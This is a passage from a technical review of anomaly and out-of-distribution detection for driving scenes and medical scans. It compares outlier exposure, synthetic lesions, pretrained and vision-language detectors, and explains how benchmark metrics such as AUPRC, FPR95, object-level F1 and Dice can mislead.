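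Rebuilding has a clearer advantage when a structure is missing or misshapen, since every small patch may look normal by itself. On the artificial circles, PatchCore learned dense circles as normal and detected sparse ones with an AUROC of 0.84 using large patches, but only 0.46 using small ones. In the brain study, one patient lacked the septum, a thin membrane between two fluid-filled spaces. Five of the 14 rebuilding models detected this, including PHANES and AutoDDPM, though a single patient is little evidence. Rebuilding also gives a clinician a healthy version of the scan for comparison, which a distance between features does not.

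On the road, resynthesis suits unknown objects that the segmentation network mislabels. It should be much less useful for a fallen tree across the lane. If the network correctly labels the tree as vegetation, the GAN will draw vegetation there too, and the original and resynthesized images will differ little. For changes in weather or location, Bogdoll and colleagues describe an autoencoder that measures how well it rebuilds a batch of video frames and compares the results with those for its training images. The difference between the two sets of results closely tracked the loss of segmentation accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Because this method needs a whole batch of frames, it could warn that the segmentation network is performing poorly in the current surroundings, but not that a crate has just appeared in the lane.

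## Substitutes for missing anomalies: pasted objects, artificial lesions and pretrained models

Developers who have too few real anomalies can train on substitutes, such as household objects pasted in from other photographs or artificial lesions added to healthy scans. They can also start from a large network already trained on millions of images, sometimes with captions. Many of the best driving detectors do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

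### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure usually changes how the main-task model learns. On ordinary street pixels the network practises its normal job, and on stand-in pixels it learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2021), combine the two aims in one loss:

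L = (1 − λ) · average of ℓ_in + λ · average of ℓ_out,

ℓ_in = −ln p_y and ℓ_out = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K) / K.

Here y is the correct class of a normal pixel, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the stand-ins. Suppose a network with the 19 Cityscapes classes gives a pixel 99% for road and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If the pixel is road, ℓ_in is 0.01. If it belongs to a stand-in object, ℓ_out is 7.1. Training can reduce ℓ_out to a minimum of ln 19, or 2.9, by making all the classes equally likely. Entropy is then at its maximum, so an entropy threshold can flag the pixel.

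The stand-ins came from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The team removed every image containing a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751 images. In each of four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, they mixed in 297 random COCO images, with λ at 0.9. Networks trained on the unlabelled objects already in Cityscapes, an easier source, had failed to generalise to other test sets, apparently because the objects were too alike.

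On the original Lost and Found test images, this training raised the AUPRC of the entropy score from 46 to 76 and cut FPR95 from 35% to 9%. The network's accuracy on its normal task, measured by the average overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU), fell from 90% to 89%. A weaker network's AUPRC rose less, from 36 to 51, and its mIoU fell by four points.

Outlier training also makes the network flag more harmless things. At an entropy threshold of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the retrained network missed 191 obstacles but raised 8,068 false alarms. The team therefore added a small linear classifier that examines each flagged region's size, shape and uncertainty and discards likely mistakes. This cut false alarms to 290 but raised missed obstacles to 308. The team trained the classifier on other labelled regions from the same test set, so it would probably do worse on a new road.

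### With and without stand-ins

The clearest before-and-after comparison on the benchmarks concerns RbA, short for "rejected by all". It uses Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes a set of masks and then classifies each one. For every pixel, RbA adds up the support q_k that the masks give to class k, and computes

s = −(tanh q₁ + … + tanh q_K).

The values of q_k do not have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have low support for every known class at once. A road pixel with support of 0.98 for road and 0.001 for each other class scores −0.77. A crate pixel with support of 0.02 for every class scores −0.38, which is higher and so more anomalous. Outlier exposure trains the network to lower the class scores of stand-in objects further.

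Shoeb and colleagues list results for RbA with and without outlier training on the SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle Track. They also tested the DINOv2 encoder themselves, using the same entropy score before and after outlier training. The table also includes PEBAL, which uses outlier training, and PixOOD, which uses DINOv2 without outlier training.

| Detector | Outlier exposure | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | Obstacle Track: FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | LostAndFound-NoKnown: FPR95 |
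|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 87.85 | 3.33 | not listed | not listed |
| RbA | Yes | 95.12 | 0.08 | 79.25 | 22.57 |
| DINOv2 with entropy | No | 42.73 | 4.27 | 36.87 | 14.86 |
| DINOv2 with entropy | Yes | 81.51 | 0.99 | 85.42 | 1.15 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 4.98 | 12.68 | not listed | not listed |
| PixOOD | No | 88.90 | 0.30 | 85.07 | 4.46 |

An FPR95 of 3.33% means 33,300 false alarms in an image with a million normal road pixels, and 0.08% means 800. RbA improved less when scored on whole obstacles, where its average F1 rose from 50 to 57. The simple entropy score gained far more AUPRC than RbA, perhaps because RbA was already good at detecting pixels that fit no class.

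Training on stand-in anomalies alone does not guarantee better detection. PEBAL adds an "anomaly" option that the network can assign to any pixel, and trains it on outlier data, yet its AUPRC on the Obstacle Track is below that of plain softmax (15.72).

### The cost to the main task

In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training lowered mIoU by 1.6 points for entropy maximisation and 2.5 points for RbA. They consider this drop highly undesirable because a vehicle encounters pedestrians and kerbs constantly but lost cargo rarely.

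One solution is to freeze the segmentation network and train a separate module to find anomalies. Zhao and colleagues describe RPL, which feeds the frozen network's internal features to such a module and reaches an FPR95 of 0.09% on the Obstacle Track. The ordinary segmentation does not change, but the vehicle now gets two maps that can conflict, for instance when the anomaly map marks a region that the segmentation map labels as road. The planning software needs a rule for choosing between them.

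UEM also leaves the original network alone. It estimates how probable a pixel's features are among the stand-ins and among normal pixels, and uses the ratio:

s = ln p_out(v) − ln p_in(v),

where v is the list of features. A rare but harmless road surface may have a low p_in, but its score stays low if p_out is lower still. UEM has an AUPRC of 94.38 on the Obstacle Track, close to RbA's 95.12, without any loss of segmentation accuracy.

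### Objects, or the look of pasting?

Many developers paste substitute anomalies into street scenes. An early driving method pasted ImageNet objects onto road images and trained a network to separate the pasted pixels from the rest. A network could do this well by learning to recognise cut edges, odd lighting or mismatched sharpness. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its objects are also pasted in.

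But edge-spotting cannot explain the results in the table, because the obstacles in both test sets were really on the road. It also cannot explain the gains in the study by Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, who used complete COCO photographs and pasted nothing. Their network was trained to make uncertain predictions across a whole photograph of, say, a kitchen, and its predictions then also became less confident for a small box on a German street.

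It is harder to dismiss the concern that some test objects are similar in kind to the COCO objects used as stand-ins for anomalies in training. COCO has a class for teddy bears, and the Obstacle Track includes stuffed toys. The objects in Fishyscapes Static come from Pascal VOC, a photograph collection whose 20 classes are all in COCO. On 30 validation images made in the same way, outlier training raised AUPRC from 28 to 81, a larger gain than on Lost and Found. The team notes that its training and test images come from separate datasets, but acknowledges that some test objects look like the stand-ins, as a dog looks like a cat.

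The benchmarks also provide evidence that stand-ins are not essential. The six best methods by AUPRC on the Obstacle Track all use them, but four of the six best on LostAndFound-NoKnown do not, including PixOOD, which ranks first. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, RbA with outlier exposure flags 23% of normal pixels when it finds 95% of the obstacle pixels, but there is no matching figure for RbA alone to show whether the stand-ins helped or hurt.

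Researchers could test this directly by removing every stand-in that resembles a test object, retraining, and measuring how much of the gain remains. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection, and methods vary in the outlier collections they use. For now, it is reasonable to expect outlier exposure to help with portable, everyday objects such as boxes and toys. Its value for detecting a collapsed scaffold or a spill of gravel is much less certain, because few such things appear in either COCO or the test sets.

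### Outliers that the model generates

Some methods generate their own outliers instead of using outside photographs. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class, draws many samples from it and keeps only the least probable ones. The network then learns to separate these virtual outliers from real training features by their energy score.

NFlowJS generates image patches with a normalizing flow, the reversible model described in the previous section. It pastes the patches into street scenes and trains the flow and the segmentation network together. The flow is trained both to give real street patches a high probability and to produce patches on which the segmentation network's predictions are uncertain. These objectives compete, so the generated patches tend to lie near the edge of the distribution of real street patches. The loss uses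 the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the "JS" in the name), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to push predictions on these patches towards equal probabilities.

Neither method requires anyone to guess which objects might appear. But both learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs from the training data, and VOS is also limited by weaknesses in the network's features. If a crate's features fall in the middle of the "road" cluster, training on virtual outliers from the cluster's edge will not help the network detect it.

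In medicine, the hardest outliers to detect are diseases that look like known ones. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) generate difficult stand-ins for such diseases by combining visual information at several scales. They report better detection than existing methods on three public datasets.

### Artificial lesions

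Lesion finders can use the same idea with healthy scans as the only raw material. CutPaste cuts a piece out of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in the image and trains a classifier to recognise the result. Foreign patch interpolation (FPI) blends in a patch from another patient's scan:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · x_other.

The network has to predict α for every pixel. If α is 0.3 and a pixel with a brightness of 80 is blended with the corresponding pixel from the other scan, which has a brightness of 180, the result has a brightness of 110 and the network should predict 0.3. Outside the patch, it should predict 0. The output can be used directly as an anomaly map, with higher values where the tissue fits its surroundings less well.

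A simple patch has straight, sharp edges that no tumour has, so a network may learn to find edges instead of lesions. The NSA method blends the patch so that brightness changes smoothly at its border. Other researchers use random, irregular shapes. AnatPaste confines the changes to particular anatomical regions of a chest X-ray, because a lesion pasted outside the body teaches the network nothing about disease. Liu and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on how the artificial lesions are designed, and that remaining differences between artificial and real lesions can limit detection.

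Even perfect blending would leave part of the gap between artificial and real lesions. Patches of healthy tissue don't reproduce the blood that a haemorrhage puts where no healthy scan has any, and pasting them in doesn't push surrounding structures out of place as a growing tumour does.

As described earlier, one winning MOOD method did little better than guessing on CT images from another benchmark, which is consistent with this concern. Artificial lesions are therefore easier to justify as a supplement to a model of normal anatomy than as the only basis for training.

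### Comparing pretrained features

DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network that Meta trained on about 142 million unlabeled images. Because it was not trained to recognize the 19 Cityscapes classes, it is less likely than a street-segmentation network to discard information that distinguishes a crate from a road. Developers can keep it frozen and compare its features for a new image with those for normal images.

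PixOOD does this for each small patch of a street scene, without training on anomalies. For every known class, it projects the features into two dimensions, models where normal examples fall and sets a threshold for how far away a patch must be to count as unfamiliar. Its FPR95 on the Obstacle Track is 0.30%, but Zhao and colleagues list 54% on the benchmark's Anomaly Track, compared with 11.6% for RbA. The Obstacle Track scores only the road surface, which varies little, while the Anomaly Track scores much more of each scene, in web photographs taken from many viewpoints. Many harmless things in those photographs will be unfamiliar to a detector trained on German city streets.

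The DINOv2 test by Shoeb and colleagues separates the effect of pretraining from that of stand-ins. Without stand-ins, maximum logit and entropy both reached an AUPRC of 42.73 on the Obstacle Track, and training with stand-ins raised this to 81.51. The pretrained encoder evidently supplied useful features, but the simple scores could not make full use of them until the network had been trained on stand-ins.

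The choice of pretrained network also matters. In the UEM experiments, DINOv2 features modelled unknown objects better than features from Swin, which learns from labels, or CLIP, which learns from captions. The benefit of pretraining is uneven in medicine. In the *MaRS* study, general pretrained features worked much better for unfamiliar tumour types than for unseen kinds of skin lesion.

Segment Anything (SAM), trained on more than 11 million images and a billion masks, outlines whatever object a user points to. Several driving methods point SAM to a detector's high-scoring pixels, which turns a ragged patch of flagged pixels into one clean shape. SAM cannot recover an object that the detector missed. A related method, LR, uses SAM's internal features and has an AUPRC of 83.70 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but an FPR95 of 100%. Some obstacles probably received no mask, so catching 95% of the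 obstacle pixels required flagging every pixel.

### Comparing images with words

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on 400 million captioned web images taught the two encoders to give matching pictures and captions similar features. To use it as a detector, developers write a short text for each known class and measure the similarity s_k between the image and each text. A common score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is

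s(x) = −max [exp(s_k / τ) / (exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ))],

where τ is a temperature that stretches small differences. Take an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three classes, and another with 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. With τ = 0.05 the top share is 67% for the first image and 40% for the second, so the second looks more unusual. With τ = 1 the shares are 35% and 34%, which are nearly impossible to tell apart.

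MCM uses only the names of known classes, but developers can also add texts for the anomalies, such as "anomalous bottle" beside "normal bottle". Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that this pair works better than the "normal" text alone. They also describe an early study whose texts named the actual test anomalies, which they call a very weak form of outlier exposure. Later methods take candidate names from dictionaries or generate them with a language model.

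In driving, He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, add CLIP to a Mask2Former detector. They want to stop false alarms on ordinary background, such as an oddly coloured sky. For each class k their method combines the segmentation network's confidence, the similarity between local features and a learned text, and the similarity between the whole image and that text:

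s = 1 − max (0.7 · confidence_k + 0.2 · local text_k + 0.1 · image text_k).

On the Anomaly Track, the new method lowered FPR95 to 3.5%, from 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method built on the same network, and raised AUPRC from 88.7 to 95.1. On the Obstacle Track it was slightly worse, with an AUPRC of 91.0 against 93.3 and an FPR95 of 0.6% against 0.2%. This would fit if the texts mainly reduce false alarms in the background, which is not scored on the Obstacle Track. Both detectors also trained on COCO outliers, so the comparison measures what language adds to stand-in anomalies but doesn't test whether it can replace them.

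*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that needs no further training. The method outlines the road as a polygon, treats gaps in the segmented road surface as possible obstacles, and uses CLIP to check whether each gap matches a Cityscapes class.

### Medical models with text

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three CLIP-type models trained on medical images and text can recognise unfamiliar images. One model was for retinal photographs, one for chest X-rays and one for lung tissue. Each model was given the names of two known conditions, for example "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy" for the eye. The unfamiliar images showed a different disease, the same conditions imaged differently, or everyday objects from ImageNet.

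The table gives the AUROC for MCM with ordinary texts, with more detailed texts, and with detailed texts plus training on 50 images of each known class. The detailed texts add information such as anatomy and lesion shape.

| Images to detect | MCM | MCM, detailed texts | Fine-tuned, detailed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye: macular degeneration, glaucoma | 0.539 | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| Eye: ultra-wide-field camera | 0.424 | 0.877 | 0.624 |
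| Eye model: everyday photographs | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| Chest: COVID-19 pneumonia | 0.537 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| Chest: CT in place of X-ray | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| Chest model: everyday photographs | 0.629 | 0.351 | 0.442 |
| Lung: squamous cell carcinoma | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.695 |
| Lung model: colon tissue | 0.398 | 0.375 | 0.499 |
| Lung model: everyday photographs | 0.519 | 0.593 | 0.667 |

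With ordinary texts, detecting an unlisted disease was little better than guessing. Detailed texts and fine-tuning helped in all three fields, but even a score of 0.78 would mean many missed cases or many false alarms. Ju and colleagues class the CT scans and the colon tissue as covariate shift because the diagnoses stay the same. Under the definitions used here, both are contextual shifts. The score of 0.50 for colon tissue is therefore poor, because other methods usually detect such shifts easily.

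With one version of the detailed texts, the chest model had an AUROC of 0.13 for telling everyday photographs from real chest X-rays, so it usually rated the photographs as more familiar. It tended to assign them all to a single medical class with high confidence. A general CLIP model with little medical training separated such photographs from scans with an AUROC of 0.99, but could not classify the scans.

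Reviewers of the paper objected that the gains were inconsistent. Ju and colleagues replied that medical models learn mostly from medical images and so are less able to recognise natural ones. This is plausible, but a hospital can't assume that a model with more medical training will be better at detecting unfamiliar images. The benchmark is also small, with two known classes per field and about 200 to 300 images in each unfamiliar group.

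### "Unseen" by which model?

Developers know which substitute anomalies they used in training, but they often cannot find out whether a large pretrained network's training data included a test object, or even the test image itself. CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs are not public, and the photographs in the Anomaly Track came from the web, as did the pretraining images. Xu and Ding argue that pretrained models call the usual definition of OOD into question because training and test data are no longer clearly separated.

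The effect of any overlap on benchmark scores is unknown. PixOOD's results are weak evidence against a large effect. If DINOv2 had benefited mainly from being trained on the test photographs, PixOOD should do well on web images, but it does far worse on them than on staged road scenes. These results come from only one method, so they are not conclusive, and training on similar kinds of object could help even if the training data contained no test images.

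This familiarity is useful in a vehicle. A crate is OOD for a segmentation network without a crate class, even if the detector's encoder has processed thousands of crates. However, a high score on "unseen" obstacles may not predict performance on rarely photographed objects, because the test obstacles may only be ones without a label in Cityscapes. Using images recorded after the network's training ended would ensure that the test images were not in the training data, but the same kinds of object could still be.

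The retinal test shows that pretraining on a disease may not help a model detect it as an anomaly either. An eye model's pretraining data very probably includes glaucoma. The test treated glaucoma as unfamiliar only because its name was missing from the list of texts, and detection was still poor with ordinary texts. MCM measures how clearly an image matches one listed name over the others, so nothing else the model has learned about the image can cause it to be flagged.

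### Language models that describe what they find

A language model that accepts images can answer in sentences, so a detector that uses one might not need a fixed list. Xu and Ding describe systems that prompt such a model to judge whether an image is abnormal. One video monitor uses an object detector to list the objects in a scene, then prompts a language model to judge whether anything about them is unusual. That could help with a known object in a strange place, but the language model gets no information about an object missing from the list. In medical anomaly detection, Liu and colleagues find that language models mostly supply descriptions and explanations, while detection still relies on differences in visual features.

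Whether a model mentions a dangerous finding can depend heavily on the wording of the request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked to report all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models usually completed the nodule work-up, so they would have scored highly on a test of that task alone.

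No model mentioned the danger in any case when told to report only the nodule, which is unsurprising because the instruction excluded everything else. The result for the nodule work-up is more worrying, since a doctor could easily ask for one without meaning to exclude an emergency.

Shin also wrote 36 driving cases that paired a vehicle ahead with a hazard such as a child entering the road. When the models were asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, they still reported the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. These hazards were more conspicuous than the radiology findings, which may explain the difference.

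The cases above were text, so the models only had to repeat a finding that was already in words. To test them on images, Shin added a star or a faint disc to 12 chest-related images. GPT-4o reported the star in 96% of images when asked to describe everything, and in none when asked to count pairs of ribs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 88% to 54%. When asked to describe everything, GPT-4o also reported foreign objects in 36% of images that had none. Shin later found that two of the 12 images were not X-rays and two were duplicates, but the pattern held without them. The results may not apply to a subtle second disease, which looks very different from a star.

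Larger or newer models did not reliably solve the problem. In 24 of the radiology cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when asked about the nodule, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%.

A second model can check the first model's reports for omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the nodule reports written by GPT-4o mini, along with the original case descriptions, and asked which critical findings the reports had left out. Claude identified the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases without one. Because the check used written findings, it cannot show whether a second model would notice a lesion that the first had failed to recognise in the image. The result suggests that systems using language models as detectors should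 include an open question about the whole image, separate from the assigned task.

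## What the benchmark scores measure

The comparisons so far rely mainly on AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95. The ranking of two detectors can change with the measure used, and a detector can score well on all three while missing many of the objects in the test.

### Three measures from ten cases

The table lists ten images, four anomalous and six normal, from highest to lowest anomaly score. In each row, the last three columns give the results when the threshold is just below that row's score, so the detector flags that image and every image above it.

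- recall = anomalies flagged / all anomalies
- precision = anomalies flagged / all images flagged
- false-positive rate = normal images flagged / all normal images

Medical papers usually call recall "sensitivity". Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

| Score | True label | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Anomaly | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Normal | 25% | 50% | 17% |
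| 0.80 | Anomaly | 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Anomaly | 75% | 75% | 17% |
| 0.60 | Normal | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.50 | Normal | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | Anomaly | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.30 | Normal | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.20 | Normal | 100% | 44% | 83% |
| 0.10 | Normal | 100% | 40% | 100% |

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, but counting pairs gives the same number. Four anomalies and six normal images make 24 pairs. The anomaly at 0.95 outscores all six normal images, those at 0.80 and 0.70 outscore five each, and the one at 0.40 outscores three. The AUROC is therefore 19/24, or 0.79. (A tie would count as half.)

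The usual way to calculate AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is to average the precision at each row where the detector finds another anomaly:

(1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.75.

For FPR95, the threshold must catch at least 95% of the anomalies, which here means all four. It has to drop below 0.40, where the detector also flags three of the six normal images, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers reverse the roles of normal and anomalous images and report the share of anomalies that pass when 95% of normal images pass, which would be 75% in the table. The ImageNet result from Li, Lu and colleagues described earlier, in which more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed, uses this reversed version.

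The rarity of anomalies affects some of these measures but not others. If each normal image in the table occurred 100 times, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, because both depend on shares of the normal images. But detecting the anomaly at 0.80 would produce 100 false alarms, and precision at that row would fall from 67% to 2%. The AUPRC would drop from 0.75 to 0.27.

For this reason, researchers prefer AUPRC for road pixels. Chan and colleagues report that in the SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle Track, obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels and the scored road surface covers 39%. Obstacles are therefore about 0.3% of the scored pixels, so random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.3 out of 100. On the Anomaly Track, where anomalies cover 14% of the pixels, random scores would give about 14. Maximum softmax has a higher AUPRC on the Anomaly Track (28) than on the Obstacle Track (16), but 28 is only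 twice what random scores would give, while 16 is about 50 times.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

Benchmarks for road obstacles usually pool the pixels of the whole test set, which gives large objects more weight. In a test set with one obstacle of 10,000 pixels and four of 100 pixels each, a detector that flags every pixel of the large obstacle and nothing else finds 10,000 of the 10,400 obstacle pixels, or 96%. Its FPR95 is 0% and its AUPRC is at least 96%, although it misses four of the five obstacles.

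Object-level measures give each obstacle equal weight. Chan and colleagues treat every connected patch of anomalous pixels as one object, k, and measure its overlap with the flagged regions that touch it, R:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ R| / |(k ∪ R) \ A|.

The numerator is the number of pixels in the object that the detector flagged. The denominator is the number of pixels in the object or the flagged regions, excluding A, the pixels that belong to other real objects. Excluding A avoids penalising a detector for covering two neighbouring obstacles with one region, since the vehicle has to avoid both.

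An object counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its sIoU exceeds a chosen overlap τ, and otherwise as missed (a false negative, FN). A flagged region counts as a false alarm (a false positive, FP) if the share of its pixels on real objects, called its positive predictive value or PPV, is τ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

In the example with five obstacles, F1 is 2 / (2 + 0 + 4), or 33%. The benchmark averages F1 over 11 values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75.

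The difference can be large in practice. On the Obstacle Track, Chan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8% for entropy maximisation, the outlier-exposure method described in the previous section. Yet even with τ at 0.25, the method missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms, for an F1 of 64%. With τ at 0.75, it missed 247. Some of the missed obstacles were partly flagged. The alarm threshold was also higher than the one used for the FPR95 figure, so the method might have found more obstacles with a lower one.

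The number of missed objects can also mislead on its own. Embedding Density, one of the normalizing flows described earlier, missed only slightly more obstacles (145) at the same τ, but it raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per image.

The benchmark's object scores also depend on a filter that deletes flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter can delete correct detections of small debris and hides false alarms scattered in tiny fragments.

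### Overlap and missed lesions in scans

For scans, the standard measure of overlap is the Dice score. If P is the flagged region and T the true lesion area,

Dice = 2·|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|).

A Dice score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. It equals the pixel-level F1 score when calculated over all the pixels or voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a scan, so it has the same bias towards large areas.

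Suppose a patient has one tumour of 9,000 voxels and three small metastases of 100 voxels each. A detector flags 9,000 voxels, of which 8,100 lie in the tumour, and misses all three metastases. Its Dice score is 2 × 8,100 / (9,000 + 9,300), or 0.89. If the patient had no metastases, the score would be 0.90, so missing three of the four lesions lowers it by 0.01.

Lesion-wise Dice corrects this by scoring each lesion separately. A common version adds up the Dice scores of the lesions found and divides by the total number of found, missed and false lesions. The same detector then scores 0.90 / 4, or 0.23. If it also flagged a speck of healthy tissue as a separate lesion, its score would fall to 0.18.

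Small lesions are also harder to outline accurately enough for a high Dice score. If a detector outlines a cube-shaped lesion at the right size but one voxel to the side, the Dice score is 97% for a cube 30 voxels wide and 67% for a cube 3 voxels wide. The Dice scores below 9% for small strokes in the brain study described earlier require much larger errors than this.

Dice is of little use for scans without lesions, because one falsely flagged voxel gives a score of 0, the same as a thousand would. Studies that measure Dice only on patients with lesions leave out false alarms on healthy people, who make up most of the patients in screening.

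### How LR can score 84, 73 and 100

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR has a high AUPRC but the worst possible FPR95, as mentioned in the previous section. Its average F1 of 72.60 is still the highest in the table below.

| Method | AUPRC | FPR95 | Average F1 | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | 89.28 | 0.65 | 61.75 | 59.74 |
| PixOOD | 85.07 | 4.46 | 44.41 | 78.47 |
| LR | 83.70 | 100.00 | 72.60 | 95.90 |
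| UEM | 81.04 | 1.45 | 46.54 | 55.77 |

LR, the method in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024), uses Segment Anything to divide the image into segments, prompting it at an evenly spaced grid of points. It then compares each segment's features with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. LR flags a segment if it is at least as similar to its five closest obstacle examples as to its five closest road examples.

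A small obstacle between two grid points may not get its own segment, and LR then treats it as free road. The original paper reports that this happened to more than 5% of the obstacles and therefore leaves FPR95 blank. The later survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists it as 100%.

Suppose that 8% of the obstacle pixels have no segment and get the same minimum score as the road. Any threshold above that minimum catches at most 92% of them. Catching 95% requires lowering the threshold to the minimum, where the detector flags every pixel in the image.

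AUPRC falls much less, because the missing pixels affect only the last 8% of the recall range. If precision averages 91% over the other 92%, the AUPRC is about 0.92 × 0.91, or 84%. The F1 score is computed at one operating threshold and doesn't require 95% recall. LR has a good F1 score because it flags whole objects cleanly, and on average 96% of a flagged region lies on a real obstacle.

FPR95 exaggerates small differences in a case like this. A detector gets 100% if it scores 5.1% of obstacle pixels as road, but could get nearly 0% if it scores 4.9% that way. On the Obstacle Track, where enough obstacles had segments, LR's FPR95 was 0.20%. Still, the 100% reflects a weakness that doesn't show in the other two scores. Lowering the threshold doesn't help LR find an obstacle that has no segment, so it would need a finer grid or a second detector to find the small ones.

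### What rarity does to an alarm

None of these scores gives the chance that an alarm is real, because that also depends on how common anomalies are where the detector is used. If 10,000 people are screened and 1% have the disease, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity will flag about 95 of the 100 people who have it and about 1,980 of the 9,900 who don't, so fewer than 5% of its alarms will be real.

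| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No disease | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms (4.6%) are true. On a benchmark where half the images show disease, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be true. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms in the screening programme to 99, and about half of all alarms would then be true. The detector is more useful for ruling disease out, since only five of the 7,925 people without an alarm (0.06%) have the disease.

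Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms in a vehicle, because the system checks so many images. A camera system that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal frames, it wrongly flags about 36 frames an hour. The pixel-level false-positive rates in driving benchmarks cannot be converted into false alarms per hour, because a rate of 0.1% of pixels could mean a small false patch in every frame or a large one in a few frames.

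Thirty-six false frames may come from fewer than 36 incidents, because consecutive frames are not independent. At 50 km/h, a vehicle moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The 36 frames might come from two shadows that each cause an alarm lasting 1.8 seconds. There would then be fewer alarms, but each would last long enough to make the vehicle brake.

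This dependence also makes it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If frames were independent, three successive false alarms would have a probability of 0.001³, and the vehicle would react wrongly about once in 28,000 hours. But if each false alarm had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 36 false frames would form about 3.6 runs with an average length of ten frames. About 81% of these runs would last at least three frames, so the vehicle would react wrongly about three times an hour.

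Missed detections can also be correlated across frames. A detector that finds 90% of obstacles in single frames would almost never miss the same obstacle in ten consecutive frames if its errors were independent. In practice, it may miss a dark tyre in all ten.

### What the numbers leave out

AUROC and AUPRC summarise performance across all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. By default, the SegmentMeIfYouCan organisers choose the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, which a vehicle on a new road would not have. Shoeb and colleagues add that the useful scores of some methods fall within a narrow range, so a slight change of threshold can greatly alter the results without affecting AUPRC. Hong and colleagues report that researchers in medical studies typically set the threshold so that 95% of normal validation images pass. Applied to the camera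 above, that rule would falsely flag 1,800 frames an hour.

The measures also leave out how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a second detector for the screening programme finds 80 of the 100 patients and raises 495 false alarms. The first detector finds 15 more patients but raises 1,485 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a patient is at least 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Missing a fast-growing cancer may well be that harmful, but missing a harmless cyst is not, and the AUROC would be the same for both conditions.

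On the road, the harm from missing an obstacle depends on its distance. An obstacle covers about 100 times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 100 metres. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h reaches it in 0.36 seconds from 10 metres and 3.6 seconds from 100 metres. Pixel-level measures therefore weight an obstacle most heavily when it is too late to react. Object-level measures remove most of this bias, but an early detection still scores no higher than a late one.

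Finally, a good ranking does not make a score a probability. Squaring every score in the table of ten images would leave AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95 exactly as they were. Calibration measures whether scores can be taken at face value, for example whether 90% of the images with a score of 0.9 are really anomalies. A common measure for classifiers, the expected calibration error, sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

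ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

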